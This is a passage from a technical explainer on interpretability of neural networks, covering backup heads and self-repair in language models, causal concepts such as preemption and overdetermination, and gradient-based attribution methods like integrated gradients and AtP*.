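A circuit can be minimal in the sense that removing any one component breaks it, and still contain components it doesn't need. In one of their examples, a network combines its components by exclusive-or, so two identical components cancel each other. The correct output is x2. A circuit of three components that compute x2, x1 and x1 gives this output, and removing any one of them breaks it, but removing both copies of x1 changes nothing. Each copy passes the but-for test, although the pair contributes nothing. This is the reverse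 of overdetermination, where each component fails the test although the pair is essential.

The problem can't arise if adding components never breaks a working circuit. Hadad and colleagues prove that this holds when the patching region includes the input region and every mixture of possible activations is also possible. A backup violates the second condition. In the preemption network, mixing the values of P and Q from different runs can give a pair that the network never produces, so the proof doesn't cover such a network unless the researcher also allows for such pairs.

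Where the condition does hold, circuits have a duality like the one for inputs. A blocking set is a group of components that, when all are altered, breaks any circuit containing none of them, so every working circuit must include at least one. The smallest circuit is the smallest set that includes at least one component from every blocking set. Hadad and colleagues searched for blocking sets of up to three components, which gave a lower limit on the circuit's size, and some circuits matched it exactly. On the vote network, this search would find no blocking sets if the outcome is the word, because blocking the answer takes six heads.

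The experiments used image networks trained on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 photographs, traffic signs, and TaxiNet, a dataset from aircraft. The components were single neurons in the digit network and convolutional filters, which detect a pattern anywhere in an image, in the others. Of the circuits chosen by testing sample inputs, only 9.5% to 46.5% were robust across the surrounding region, depending on the dataset. The verified circuits were all robust, as the method requires, and slightly larger. Verified digit circuits averaged 15.8 neurons, compared with 12.6 for the sampling-based ones, and each took about ten minutes to find instead of less than a second.

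The patching results are more relevant to the experiments with language models. Of the circuits found by zero or mean ablation, between 33% and 63% stayed accurate across the full range of replacement values. The others worked for the replacement value the researcher chose, but could fail for another value the same components might produce. Hadad and colleagues didn't test language models, and they acknowledge that verifiers can't yet handle the most advanced networks.

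Even a proven circuit may not contain the component that produced the output. In the preemption network with B held at 1, P and Q might each be patched to any value from 0 to 3. If the circuit contains only Q, then Q writes 3 minus P's patched value, so the sum is always 3. If it contains only P, patching Q can raise the sum to 6. Both circuits guarantee the word "Mary", but only the circuit containing Q guarantees the original margin. A researcher who requires the margin to match would therefore prove that the smallest circuit is Q alone, even though Q wrote 0 in the run being explained.

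## What do backup heads and self-repair show?

The preemption network is a toy, but trained language models also contain backups, which nobody designed. The first examples came from a routine check in 2022, when Wang and colleagues ablated the three name-mover heads they had found in GPT-2 small, all at once, to check for any they had missed. The margin between the right name and the wrong one fell by only 5%. They repeated their search on the ablated model, found other heads now copying the right name into the output, and called the eight with the largest direct effects backup name movers.

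Before the ablation, four of these eight heads behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, one favored the first mention of the repeated name, and one seemed to copy the subject of each clause. So a "backup" head may have been doing something quite different while the name movers were working.

### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. But *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, trained without dropout. The study used 1,209 prompts that ask for facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played.

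They measured each layer's importance by its direct effect and by the total effect of replacing its output with values from other prompts. The total effect should be at least as large as the direct effect, since ablating a layer also disrupts what later layers compute from its output. But it was smaller for most layers and prompts.

To find out why, they ablated one layer at a time and recorded how much each later layer contributed. When they ablated attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that regrew severed heads. Late MLPs also lowered the top token's score less than before. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

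The compensation was also quite regular across prompts. At layer 23 of 32, a straight line relating the lost contribution to the compensation explained 92% of the variation. That figure measures how well the line fits, not how much of the loss the model recovered. Almost all the compensation at that layer came from the MLPs rather than another attention layer.

### Repair across models and tokens

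In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single heads instead of whole layers, on ordinary training text instead of one task. They measured self-repair as the gap between a head's direct and total effects. If a head contributes 0.5 to the right token's logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several models showed self-repair on the 2% of tokens where they contributed most.

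The repair was incomplete on average and varied widely. Ablating the same head could worsen the prediction by the head's full contribution on one token and have no effect on another, and on some tokens it improved the prediction. For some heads, the size of the contribution didn't predict the effect of ablation at all.

Some of this repair involves no backup. The final normalization step divides the residual stream by a number S that grows with the stream's overall size. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so S falls to a smaller value S′ and the remaining contributions count for more. If d is the head's direct effect, and no later component responds, the correct token's logit changes by

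(S/S′ − 1) × logit − (S/S′) × d

Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so normalization alone makes up for more than half of the lost contribution. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this effect offsets around 30% of a head's contribution on average.

However, rescaling doesn't change which name scores higher, apart from the small effect of any constant bias. So when the outcome being explained is the word the model outputs, this part of self-repair gives no reason to suspect preemption.

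The rest of the repair comes from later heads and MLP neurons. A few neurons often account for much of this. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, a single neuron made up for 10% of one head's contribution on over 40% of the tokens tested. The neurons involved varied from prompt to prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of tokens.

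Many of these neurons had been lowering the right token's score and lowered it less after the ablation, so it's debatable whether they were backups. Broadly similar opposition also occurs without ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that adjacent layers partly cancel each other in five of seven model families, though not in GPT-2.

### Finding the backups of a known component

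These early studies, all on models that are weak by current standards, established that backups exist but gave no general way to find them. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, start from a set of primary heads that the researcher already knows and look for heads that matter more once that set is gone. A head u gets the score

score(u) = E(z_S − z_S+u) − E(z − z_u)

Here z is the list of logits from the intact model, z_u is the list with u removed, z_S is the list with the primary set removed, and z_S+u is the list with both removed. E measures the size of a change as its variance across tokens, weighted by the model's original probabilities and averaged over prompts. A head that matters equally with and without the primary set scores 0, however important it is.

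The subtraction is necessary because a completely dormant backup can look the same as an irrelevant component in the intact model. Gong and colleagues prove this with a small example. The primary supplies the whole signal for the answer while it is present, and the signal depends on the backup's activation once the primary is removed. An unrelated component has the same activation as the backup. In the intact model, changing either one doesn't affect the answer, so their activations, derivatives and single-ablation effects are identical. Once the primary is removed, ablating the backup destroys the answer, while ablating the unrelated component still has no effect.

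Our preemption network gives the same result when we compare Q with a dead head, which always writes 0. In the actual run, both write 0, removing either changes nothing, and adding a little to either output would raise the sum equally. If P is removed, Q writes 3, while the dead head still writes 0.

The proof covers only scores based on those three measurements, and other information from the intact model can reveal a backup. For instance, ranking heads by how strongly they attend to the right name identifies GPT-2 small's backups very well without ablation, but this requires knowing beforehand what sort of head to look for.

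Gong and colleagues also show that the extra ablation measures interactions between heads. With one primary head, the growth in a candidate's effect equals the cross-interaction of the two heads, which is 3 for P and Q. With three primary heads, the change in the candidate's effect is the sum of seven interactions: three with single primaries, three with pairs of them, and one with all three. For 141 candidates, the method needs 283 runs per prompt, compared with 567 to measure the pairwise interactions alone. But interactions with opposite signs can cancel, and one can't tell from the total which primary head the candidate was backing up.

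### How well it works in GPT-2 small

On the IOI task, removing the three name movers lowered the average margin by 0.28, from 2.57 to 2.29. This 11% loss is larger than the 5% Wang and colleagues found, perhaps because Gong and colleagues used zero ablation and a single sentence template. Removing only the eight backups lowered the margin by 0.30. Removing all eleven heads lowered it by 1.30, almost twice the sum of their individual effects (0.67).

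Gong and colleagues tested whether their score, conditional co-ablation, ranks the eight known backups above the other 133 candidates. They report the ROC-AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup, with 0.5 as chance. Conditional co-ablation reached 0.941. The best standard attribution score, which estimates each head's importance in the intact model, was a gradient-based one at 0.665. Measuring importance only after removing the name movers gave 0.758, so most of the improvement over the gradient-based score comes from comparing the model with and without the name movers. But only four of the eight heads that conditional co-ablation ranked highest were known backups, and two other measures from the intact model did about as well over the full ranking. Ranking heads by how closely the size of their output varies with that of the name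 movers reached 0.93, and ranking them by attention to the correct name reached 0.96.

The ranking depends on which heads are removed, not just on how much damage their removal does. As a control, they searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change in the output. Removing these sets instead of the name movers gave an average ROC-AUC of only 0.40. Normalization doesn't explain the ranking either, since holding the normalization scale fixed raised the ROC-AUC to 0.983.

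The benchmark favors this kind of method because Wang and colleagues identified the backups by removing the name movers and measuring direct effects. Ranking heads by how much their direct effects grow after the same removal scores 0.971. Gong and colleagues therefore used only the intact model to build a second list of five dormant heads. They looked for heads that contribute weakly but attend to the right name and can copy it. Their method scored 0.983 on this list, while single ablation scored 0.444.

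### Stopping the backups from responding

A head may respond to the removal of other heads without protecting the answer. To test whether the responses protect it, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze other heads at their outputs from the intact model. Freezing the eight known backups lowered the margin by a further 0.57, and freezing the eight heads that their method ranked highest lowered it by 0.90. Freezing eight random heads lowered it by 0.27, with wide variation.

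A larger loss doesn't indicate better identification, though. Freezing the eight heads ranked highest by the gradient-based score lowered the margin by 1.36, even though none of them were known backups. The test shows that a group's response helps preserve the answer, but other groups may help too.

The direct contributions show how much other heads help. The last row of components in the table is the margin minus the heads' contributions.

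| Contribution to the margin | Intact model | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| Eight known backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| MLPs and everything else | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Total margin | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The eight known backup heads gained about 1.1 and the other heads about 1.2, so the known backups account for only about half of the compensation among heads. The other heads had counted against the answer on balance, so some of their gain may come from heads that stopped doing so.

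Rushing and Nanda warn that some apparent repair may be only a side effect of the unnatural states that ablation creates. The backups' gradual response is some evidence against this. When Gong and colleagues reduced the name movers' outputs by a quarter, a half and three-quarters, the backups grew steadily more important. They had already begun to respond at the smallest reduction, which is less likely than complete removal to create an unnatural state.

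### Beyond the IOI backups

The evidence from other mechanisms is weaker. Gong and colleagues tested four kinds of primary head in GPT-2 small, each with three prompt formats. They measured how much of the repair disappeared when they froze each candidate head. Their score correlated positively with this measure in 11 of the 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

They also tested eight other models with up to 8 billion parameters, using induction heads, which help a model continue a sequence it has seen before. They removed each model's top four induction heads along with ten heads chosen by their method. In all eight models, this did more damage than removing ten random heads. But removing heads chosen by a gradient-based score from the intact model did slightly more damage on average across model families. These tests don't show that the chosen heads were backups, because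 removing ten heads that were already important would also do more damage than removing ten random ones. Rushing and Nanda had also observed informally that induction heads don't seem to be repaired.

Compensation also occurs outside language models. In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) removed all the blocks of one type from an image classifier. Accuracy fell by 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the losses from removing each block alone. Scrambled disturbances of the same size, applied to the same blocks, compounded much less, so the effect depended on what the blocks computed.

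### Which causal pattern is it?

McGrath and colleagues ask whether the component responsible for an output is the one that acts in the intact network or the ones that compensate after an ablation. They suggest that Halpern's theory might help answer this. In their toy model of self-repair, the backup adds nothing while the main component has its usual value, and supplies that value if the main component changes. Our preemption network has the same structure, and Mueller also classes backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption.

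Rushing and Nanda describe how one transformer head could stop its backup from acting, which would be early preemption. An earlier component outputs a request to copy a name. The first head able to copy the name does so and signals that the task is complete. If that head is missing, the request remains and a later head responds to it. In the preemption network, B is the request and P's output is the completion signal.

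They call this hypothesis speculative but offer some evidence for it. When they gave the backup name movers the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups began copying names. They also found that some heads contributed less when their own output was added to their input, as if its presence meant that no further contribution was needed.

But GPT-2 small's backup heads already contributed 0.57 as a group in the intact model. One of them, head 10.6, contributed 0.07 with the name movers present and 0.21 without them. This is closer to partial overdetermination, in which the backup already contributes something and would contribute more if the primary head were missing.

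Whether P is a cause by itself then depends on how much the backup, Q, already writes. Suppose that P writes 3, the threshold for "Mary" is 2, and Q rises to 3 if we remove P. If Q normally writes 1, removing P while holding Q at 1 changes the answer to "John", so under Halpern's 2015 definition P is a cause and Q is not part of any cause. If Q normally writes 2, that is enough for "Mary" without P, so P and Q are only a joint cause.

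| Pattern | But-for test: primary | But-for test: backup | Halpern–Pearl (2015): primary | Halpern–Pearl (2015): backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early preemption (P writes 3, Q writes 0) | Not a cause | Not a cause | Cause | Not a cause |
| Partial overdetermination (P writes 3, Q writes 1) | Not a cause | Not a cause | Cause | Not a cause |
| Partial overdetermination (P writes 3, Q writes 2) | Not a cause | Not a cause | Part of a joint cause | Part of a joint cause |
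| Late preemption (Suzy and Billy) | Not a cause | Not a cause | Cause | Not a cause |

The but-for verdicts depend on the backup compensating well enough to preserve the answer. If it doesn't, the primary is a but-for cause and the patterns no longer differ on that point.

Late preemption hardly applies to a single forward pass. It requires the effect to stop the backup, as the shattering stops Billy's rock. In a transformer, the answer comes last and no component in that pass takes it as input, so it can't stop any component from contributing. If an earlier head's output suppresses a later head, the later head is cut off before the answer exists, which is early preemption. Late preemption could occur when a model generates a longer text, because a word it has already written might prevent a later passage from leading to the same word.

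### From averages to one prompt

We can apply the Halpern–Pearl test to the averages for GPT-2 small by removing the name movers and holding everything else at its original value. The average margin then falls by the name movers' full contribution, from 2.57 to about 0.05. If we froze only the eight known backups, the other heads would still change in response, and the margin would be about 1.7.

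This is almost exactly where the verdict changes. If the remaining margin on a prompt is below zero, the answer becomes "John", so there is a cause made up only of name movers. If it is above zero, the other components were enough for "Mary", and any cause that includes name movers must also include something else. With an average so close to zero, both kinds of prompt probably occur, but the published averages don't show how often.

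The average effect of removing all eleven heads similarly combines two kinds of prompts. The model still chose the right name on 71% of prompts, so on those prompts even the name movers and their known backups together were not a but-for cause of the word. They presumably were on most of the other prompts.

To classify a single output, a researcher has to record what the primary and backup heads wrote on that prompt, then remove the primary heads twice, once with the other components free to respond and once with them frozen. Knowing that a head usually has a backup isn't enough, because Rushing and Nanda found that later components could make up for a head's loss on one token but not on another.

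## Does a backup switch on, or was it opposing all along?

When researchers remove a head and a later component contributes more to the answer, that component may have been dormant and switched on, as the word "backup" suggests. Or it may have been pushing against the answer all along and stopped once the signal it opposed was gone. If its contribution rises by 3, it could have gone from 0 to 3 or from −3 to 0.

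### Copy suppression

The first mechanism of the second kind that anyone worked out in detail is copy suppression. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, one of the two heads that Wang and colleagues had found lowering the score of the right name. It works in three steps:

1. Earlier components predict a word that already appears in the text. After "All's fair in love and", they predict "love".
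2. Head 10.7 attends to the earlier "love".
3. The head lowers the score of "love", which makes "war" more likely.

When McDougall and colleagues deleted everything the head does except suppress copied words, they preserved 76.9% of its effect on ordinary text. In IOI sentences the copied word is the right answer, so the head makes that answer less likely. Removing the name movers weakens the prediction, so the head suppresses it less and the margin partly recovers, even though no head has taken over the copying.

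To measure how much this matters, McDougall and colleagues removed the three name movers and added up the changes in what all later heads contributed. Head 10.7 and a similar head, 11.10, supplied 39% of the total gain. Other heads that had not been strongly negative began contributing after the removal, and McDougall and colleagues concluded that these work by a different mechanism. They therefore found signs of both kinds of repair on a single task.

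### Ablations as doses

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that one explanation covers most of this. They varied the strength of the signal because an ordinary ablation gives only two measurements, before and after, which can't distinguish a component that switches on from one that responds gradually.

Ahmad and colleagues ran their main experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which judge whether a statement is true or false. Each statement has a partner that differs only in one detail that reverses its truth. In each model, they found one or two neurons, which they call the core, that account for much of the verdict. Replacing the core's values with those from the partner statement removed a little over half of the margin between the right and wrong verdicts.

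Suppose a core neuron has the value a on one statement and a′ on its partner, with midpoint m. Setting the neuron to some value v then corresponds to a dose of

λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

The original value gives a dose of 1 and the partner's value gives −1. At the midpoint, the dose is 0 and the neuron carries no information about which statement is true. For example, if the neuron is 5 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, the midpoint is 3. Zero ablation then gives a dose of −1.5, which signals "false" more strongly than the false statement's value does, rather than just deleting the signal.

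Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average if the reference prompts are balanced, but the dose varies from prompt to prompt. When Ahmad and colleagues mean-ablated name mover 9.6 in GPT-2 small, the dose was below −1 or above 1 on 40% of prompt pairs, compared with 8% for name mover 9.9. This variation may help explain why Rushing and Nanda found self-repair so noisy, although nobody has measured how much of the noise it causes.

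To find out what a later unit does at a given dose, Ahmad and colleagues nest one intervention inside another:

1. They set the core to the chosen dose on the original statement and let everything later respond.
2. They do the same on the partner statement, with the core set equally far from the midpoint on the other side.
3. They copy the later unit's activation from the partner's run into the original's run and record how much the margin falls.

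The fall is the unit's contribution at that dose. A negative contribution means that the unit opposes the right verdict. Ahmad and colleagues propose that the contribution follows a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ

The constant, own, is what the unit contributes when the core carries no information, and the slope γ is how strongly the unit responds to the core. A unit with a negative slope is called a counterweight, and one with a positive slope is called a relay. For one neuron in Mistral-7B, the constant and the slope are both about −0.4, so the line predicts contributions of −0.8 in the original run, −0.4 at a dose of 0, and 0 at a dose of −1. The measured contributions were about −0.76 in the original run and 0.04 at a dose of −1.

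A counterweight pushes against the core whichever way the core points, so at negative doses it can push toward the original answer. On true statements, for example, one neuron in Gemma-2-9B went from −1.42 at a dose of 1 to 0.47 at a dose of −1. An ablation that happens to produce a negative dose can therefore make a counterweight look like a backup supplying the answer.

### What the straight line shows

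Of the 81 later units that the core could affect, 52 counterweights and 16 relays had slopes reliably different from zero. Ahmad and colleagues chose units that raise or lower words such as "true" and "wrong", so the ratio may differ among other units. They describe all 68 as following the law, but a nonzero slope shows only that a unit responds to the core. A unit that switches on suddenly could also have one.

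The evidence for a straight line comes from intermediate doses. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions measured at ½ and −½ with a typical error of 9% of the unit's range, and they explained between 65% and 91% of the variation, depending on the model. A switch would stay at its resting value until the signal fell far enough, then jump, so the results count against a switch that flips at the same level on every prompt.

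The measurements don't show that the response is exactly straight. A quadratic curve reduced the misfit at the intermediate doses to about a sixth of the straight line's, and the responses flattened at doses below −1. The measurements are also averages over hundreds of statement pairs. If a unit switched on at a different level for each prompt, and those levels were spread evenly, its average response would be a straight line. We would need to test intermediate doses on a particular prompt to rule out a switch in that output.

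Ahmad and colleagues also report that units respond more strongly when their input weights align with what the core writes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models. This suggests the connection exists before any ablation. But a dormant backup would also need such a connection to respond when the core is removed.

They repeated the experiment on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, with name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Ten heads of the known circuit come late enough to respond. Seven responded reliably and roughly linearly, all with negative slopes. Head 10.7 had the steepest slope, at −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13. Two of the other three heads barely responded. The third, head 11.10, had a curved response that became nearly straight when they controlled head 10.7 along with the core, which suggests that it receives much of the core's signal through head 10.7.

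A negative slope doesn't mean that a head opposed the answer in the original run. Five of the seven heads are backup name movers, and the known backups as a group supported "Mary" even with the name movers present. The true-or-false task has similar cases. One unit in Mistral-7B has a constant of 0.30 and a slope of −0.08, so the line gives a contribution of 0.22 in the original run and 0.30 at a dose of 0. By this estimate, the unit already supported the right verdict in the original run, and the core was reducing that support.

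Ahmad and colleagues therefore have good evidence that many later units already respond to the core before an ablation, but weaker evidence that self-repair is always the release of opposition. They tested one main task at a single position in the text, plus IOI. They acknowledge that they can't rule out a component that ignores the core in normal operation and activates only after an ablation.

### Splitting repair into three parts

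A study of compression measures how much repair comes from released suppression. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, wanted to know why reducing a model's numerical precision or removing its parts can do more harm in larger models. They ablated heads that retrieve the right name in IOI sentences and split the result as follows:

fall in margin = contribution lost − released suppression − backup response − normalization

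Released suppression is the change in what the copy-suppression heads write. The backup response is the net change in all other heads and MLPs, except the ablated heads. Normalization covers the final rescaling of the residual stream.

Gupta and colleagues removed ten retrieval heads from GPT-2 XL and measured 0.97 logits of repair. Of this, 0.51 logits came from the backup response, 0.32 from released suppression, and 0.14 from normalization. The copy-suppression heads lowered the margin by only 0.41 logits in the intact model, so they had little suppression left to release. With twenty or more heads removed, the backup response was at least twice the released suppression.

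The proportions varied widely within the Pythia family, whose models were all trained on the same data in the same order. The table shows results, in logits, for three of these models after ablations of similar size. A negative fall means the margin rose.

| Model | Contribution lost | Released suppression | Backup response | Normalization | Fall in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
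| Pythia-1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.02 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

Repair in the smallest model was mostly released suppression, while in Pythia-1B it was almost entirely the backup response. The largest model had little of either, so most of the damage reached the output. Still, preventing selected backup heads in that model from responding lowered the margin by another 0.30, although the net response of all remaining heads outside the copy-suppression group was only 0.07. Some heads may have been responding in opposite directions.

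Self-repair could still have a single explanation despite the large backup response. That response is what remains after subtracting the effect of copy-suppression heads. Gupta and colleagues counted only two of these heads in each Pythia model, so any other component that stopped opposing the answer would appear in the table as backup. Their totals also don't show whether the backups responded suddenly or gradually, so all of them could still follow the straight-line law.

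Another of their experiments is harder to explain with a single mechanism. They removed the retrieval heads' signal only from the inputs of selected later heads. The copy-suppression heads again suppressed the answer less, but the backup heads, which had contributed more after the full ablation, hardly changed or contributed slightly less. The backup heads therefore seem to respond to wider changes in the network, while copy suppression depends on the direct signal. This agrees with McDougall and colleagues' conclusion that the mechanisms differ, even if both produce a gradual response.

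### The same ablation with different causes

Three small networks show which measurements can distinguish these possibilities. In each, head P writes 4, and the answer is "Mary" if the heads' outputs sum to at least 2.

- **Switch.** Head Q writes 3 if P writes less than 1, and otherwise 0.
- **Graded backup.** Q writes 3 − 0.75P, so it writes 0 in the original run.
- **Opponent.** A steady head S always writes 3, and head O writes −0.75P.

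| P writes | Switch: Q | Switch: sum | Graded backup: Q | Graded backup: sum | Opponent: O | Opponent: sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | −3 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.75 | 3.75 | −2.25 | 3.75 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 | 3.5 | −1.5 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.25 | 3.25 | −0.75 | 3.25 |
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Removing P has the same result in all three networks. The sum falls from 4 to 3, the answer stays "Mary", and the responding head's output rises by 3. Intermediate values of P's output distinguish the switch from the other two, because its answer becomes "John" when P writes 1. But the graded backup and the opponent produce the same sum at every step. A straight line is therefore evidence against a sudden switch, but it doesn't rule out preemption, because Q's output in the original preemption network also rises by exactly as much as P's falls.

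However, the causes of "Mary" differ. In the switch and graded backup networks, P is a cause under Halpern's 2015 definition, because removing it while holding Q at 0 gives "John". Q is not a cause. In the switch network, P even passes the but-for test if we allow 1 as an alternative value.

In the opponent network, the steady head S is a but-for cause, since the sum without it is only 1. P fails the but-for test, because no value of P from 0 to 4 changes the answer. P still counts as a cause under Halpern's definition, but only if O keeps writing −3 after P is removed. Holding O fixed this way is questionable, because O was opposing only what P wrote. If we let O respond, removing P also removes the opposition (a case of double prevention), and P's total effect on the margin is only 1.

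Freezing the responding head can't tell us which network we have. If we remove P and hold Q or O at its original output, the sum is 0 in all three. We can instead remove the responding head twice, once from the intact network and once after removing P:

- Removing O from the intact network raises the sum from 4 to 7. Once P is gone, removing O changes nothing.
- Removing Q from the intact network changes nothing. Once P is gone, removing Q lowers the sum from 3 to 0 and changes the answer to "John".

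Conditional co-ablation, the method of Gong and colleagues, averages this comparison over prompts. To explain one output, a researcher would have to make the comparison on the prompt that produced it, then reduce P in steps to see whether a backup responds suddenly or gradually.

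## Does a zero gradient mean no causal role?

Testing a component by changing it takes at least one run of the network, so testing every neuron in a large model is too slow. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Researchers therefore often estimate effects from gradients. The gradient of the margin with respect to an activation is the rate at which the margin changes when that activation changes slightly, including effects through later components. One backward pass gives this rate for every activation.

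Attribution patching multiplies the rate by the change that a patch would make:

estimated effect = (a′ − a) × ∂m/∂a

Here a is the activation on the prompt being explained, a′ is its value on the corrupted prompt, and m is the margin. The estimate is exact if m changes linearly between a and a′. Otherwise, it amounts to a but-for test on a tiny change in the activation, scaled up on the assumption that the margin keeps changing at the same rate.

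### Two inputs and a ceiling

Take y = min(1, x1 + x2), with both inputs at 1. The sum is 2, so a small change in either input leaves y at 1, and both gradients are 0. Removing either input also leaves y at 1, and only removing both brings it to 0. This is overdetermination. The gradient and the but-for test both fail to detect either input's causal role because neither a small change nor a single removal takes the sum below 1.

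The gradient can be zero even when a function has only one input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 after that. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, yet setting x to 0 lowers f from 1 to 0. So x is a but-for cause of the output, and it is the only cause. A zero gradient shows that the function is flat at that point (saturation), but it doesn't show how many causes the output has.

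Overdetermination does not always produce a zero gradient. In the overdetermination network, the margin is a plain sum, so its gradient with respect to each head is 1. If the outcome is the word rather than the margin, every gradient is 0 away from the threshold, even for a head that is decisive by itself.

Some researchers instead measure the outcome by how far the patched model's probabilities diverge from the original ones. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, point out that this divergence and its gradient are both 0 in the original run, so attribution patching gives every component a score of 0.

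### Averaging the slope

One repair, DeepLIFT, compares the input with a reference input and uses the average slope between them. If the reference is 0 for both inputs, the sum goes from 0 to 2 while y goes from 0 to 1, so the slope is 1/2. Each input changes by 1, so each gets a score of 1/2.

Sundararajan and colleagues object that DeepLIFT can give different scores to two networks that always produce the same output. Their example uses these two:

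- max(0, max(0, x1) − 1 − max(0, x2))
- max(0, max(0, x1 − 1) − max(0, x2))

With x1 = 3, x2 = 1 and a reference of 0, DeepLIFT gives x1 and x2 attributions of 1.5 and −0.5 in the first network, but 2 and −1 in the second.

They propose integrated gradients, which averages the ordinary gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x:

score of input i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

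In the two-input case, with a baseline of 0, both inputs equal α at each point on the line. The gradient is 1 until α reaches 1/2 and 0 afterwards, so each input again gets 1/2. The single saturated input gets 2 × 1/2 = 1. Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 points along the line are usually enough to approximate the integral.

The table adds a function that needs both inputs.

| Function and input | Gradient at the input | Gradient at the baseline | Integrated gradients | Loss from removing one input |
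|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, x1 + x2) at (1, 1), either enough | 0 | 1 | 1/2 each | 0 |
| max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) at (1, 1), both needed | 1 | 0 | 1/2 each | 1 |
| min(1, x) at x = 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Like Shapley values, integrated gradients gives the same scores whether either input alone is enough or both are needed. The gradients at the two ends of the integration path do differ between these cases. This is why gradient methods find no OR edges by noising and, as Chen and colleagues also report, no AND edges by denoising.

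### The choice of baseline and path

Each input gets one half when the baseline is 0. If the baseline is 0.5 for both inputs, their sum is already 1, so the gradient is 0 along the whole line and both inputs get 0. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that carries no signal, such as a black image. In a patching experiment the corrupted prompt serves as the baseline, so the scores explain only the contrast with that prompt.

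They also depend on the path. If we raise x1 to 1 before raising x2, x1 gets all the credit, and the reverse order gives it all to x2. The straight line raises both together but doesn't always divide the credit equally. With x1 = 1 and x2 = 3, the sum reaches the ceiling a quarter of the way along, so the inputs get 1/4 and 3/4, although either alone would have reached it. The Shapley value, which averages over the two orders, gives each 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a similar disagreement over min(x1, x2) and call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

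Their formal case for integrated gradients begins with four properties:

- **Completeness.** The scores add up to the difference between the output at the input and at the baseline.
- **Implementation invariance.** Networks that compute the same function get the same scores.
- **Linearity.** The scores for a weighted sum of two networks are the weighted sum of their scores.
- **Dummy.** An input that the function doesn't depend on gets 0.

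Any method that integrates gradients along a path has these properties. Among single-path methods, only the one that uses a straight line always gives equal scores to inputs with equal values and interchangeable roles. Some averages over several paths, including the Shapley value, also satisfy all five requirements. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) likewise cautions that each uniqueness result fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

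Implementation invariance also has both benefits and drawbacks for identifying actual causes. An implementation-invariant method depends only on which inputs lead to which outputs, so it can't distinguish preemption from overdetermination any more than abductive and contrastive explanations can. If it also treats interchangeable inputs equally, it must give Billy as much credit as Suzy.

### Two ways attention can flatten a gradient

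An attention head computes a score for each position, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Suppose a head chooses between two positions and scores the first 5 points higher. The first gets a weight of 0.993, and the gradient of that weight with respect to the score gap is only 0.0066 per point. If patching the head's query reverses the gap to −5, the weight falls by 0.987, but extrapolating from the gradient gives a fall of only 0.066.

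Kramár and colleagues found that this kind of error hides many important queries and keys (the signals that determine the scores). Their AtP\* method recalculates the softmax exactly with the patched query or key and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes. In the example, AtP\* would use the full drop of 0.987.

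Attention can also produce a zero gradient through redundancy, as Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) show in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*. Suppose two positions each have a weight of 0.5 and carry the same information. If we remove either score, softmax moves its weight to the other position and the head's output stays the same. For position j, the gradient with respect to its score is

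∂z/∂aⱼ = sⱼ × Σₖ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

where z is the output, s is a weight, and g is the effect on z of a small increase in that weight. This formula covers both cases. When one position has nearly all the weight, every other sₖ is close to 0. When several positions carry the same information, the differences gⱼ − gₖ are close to 0. In the first case, patching one query can still change the answer, while in the second we have to change several scores together.

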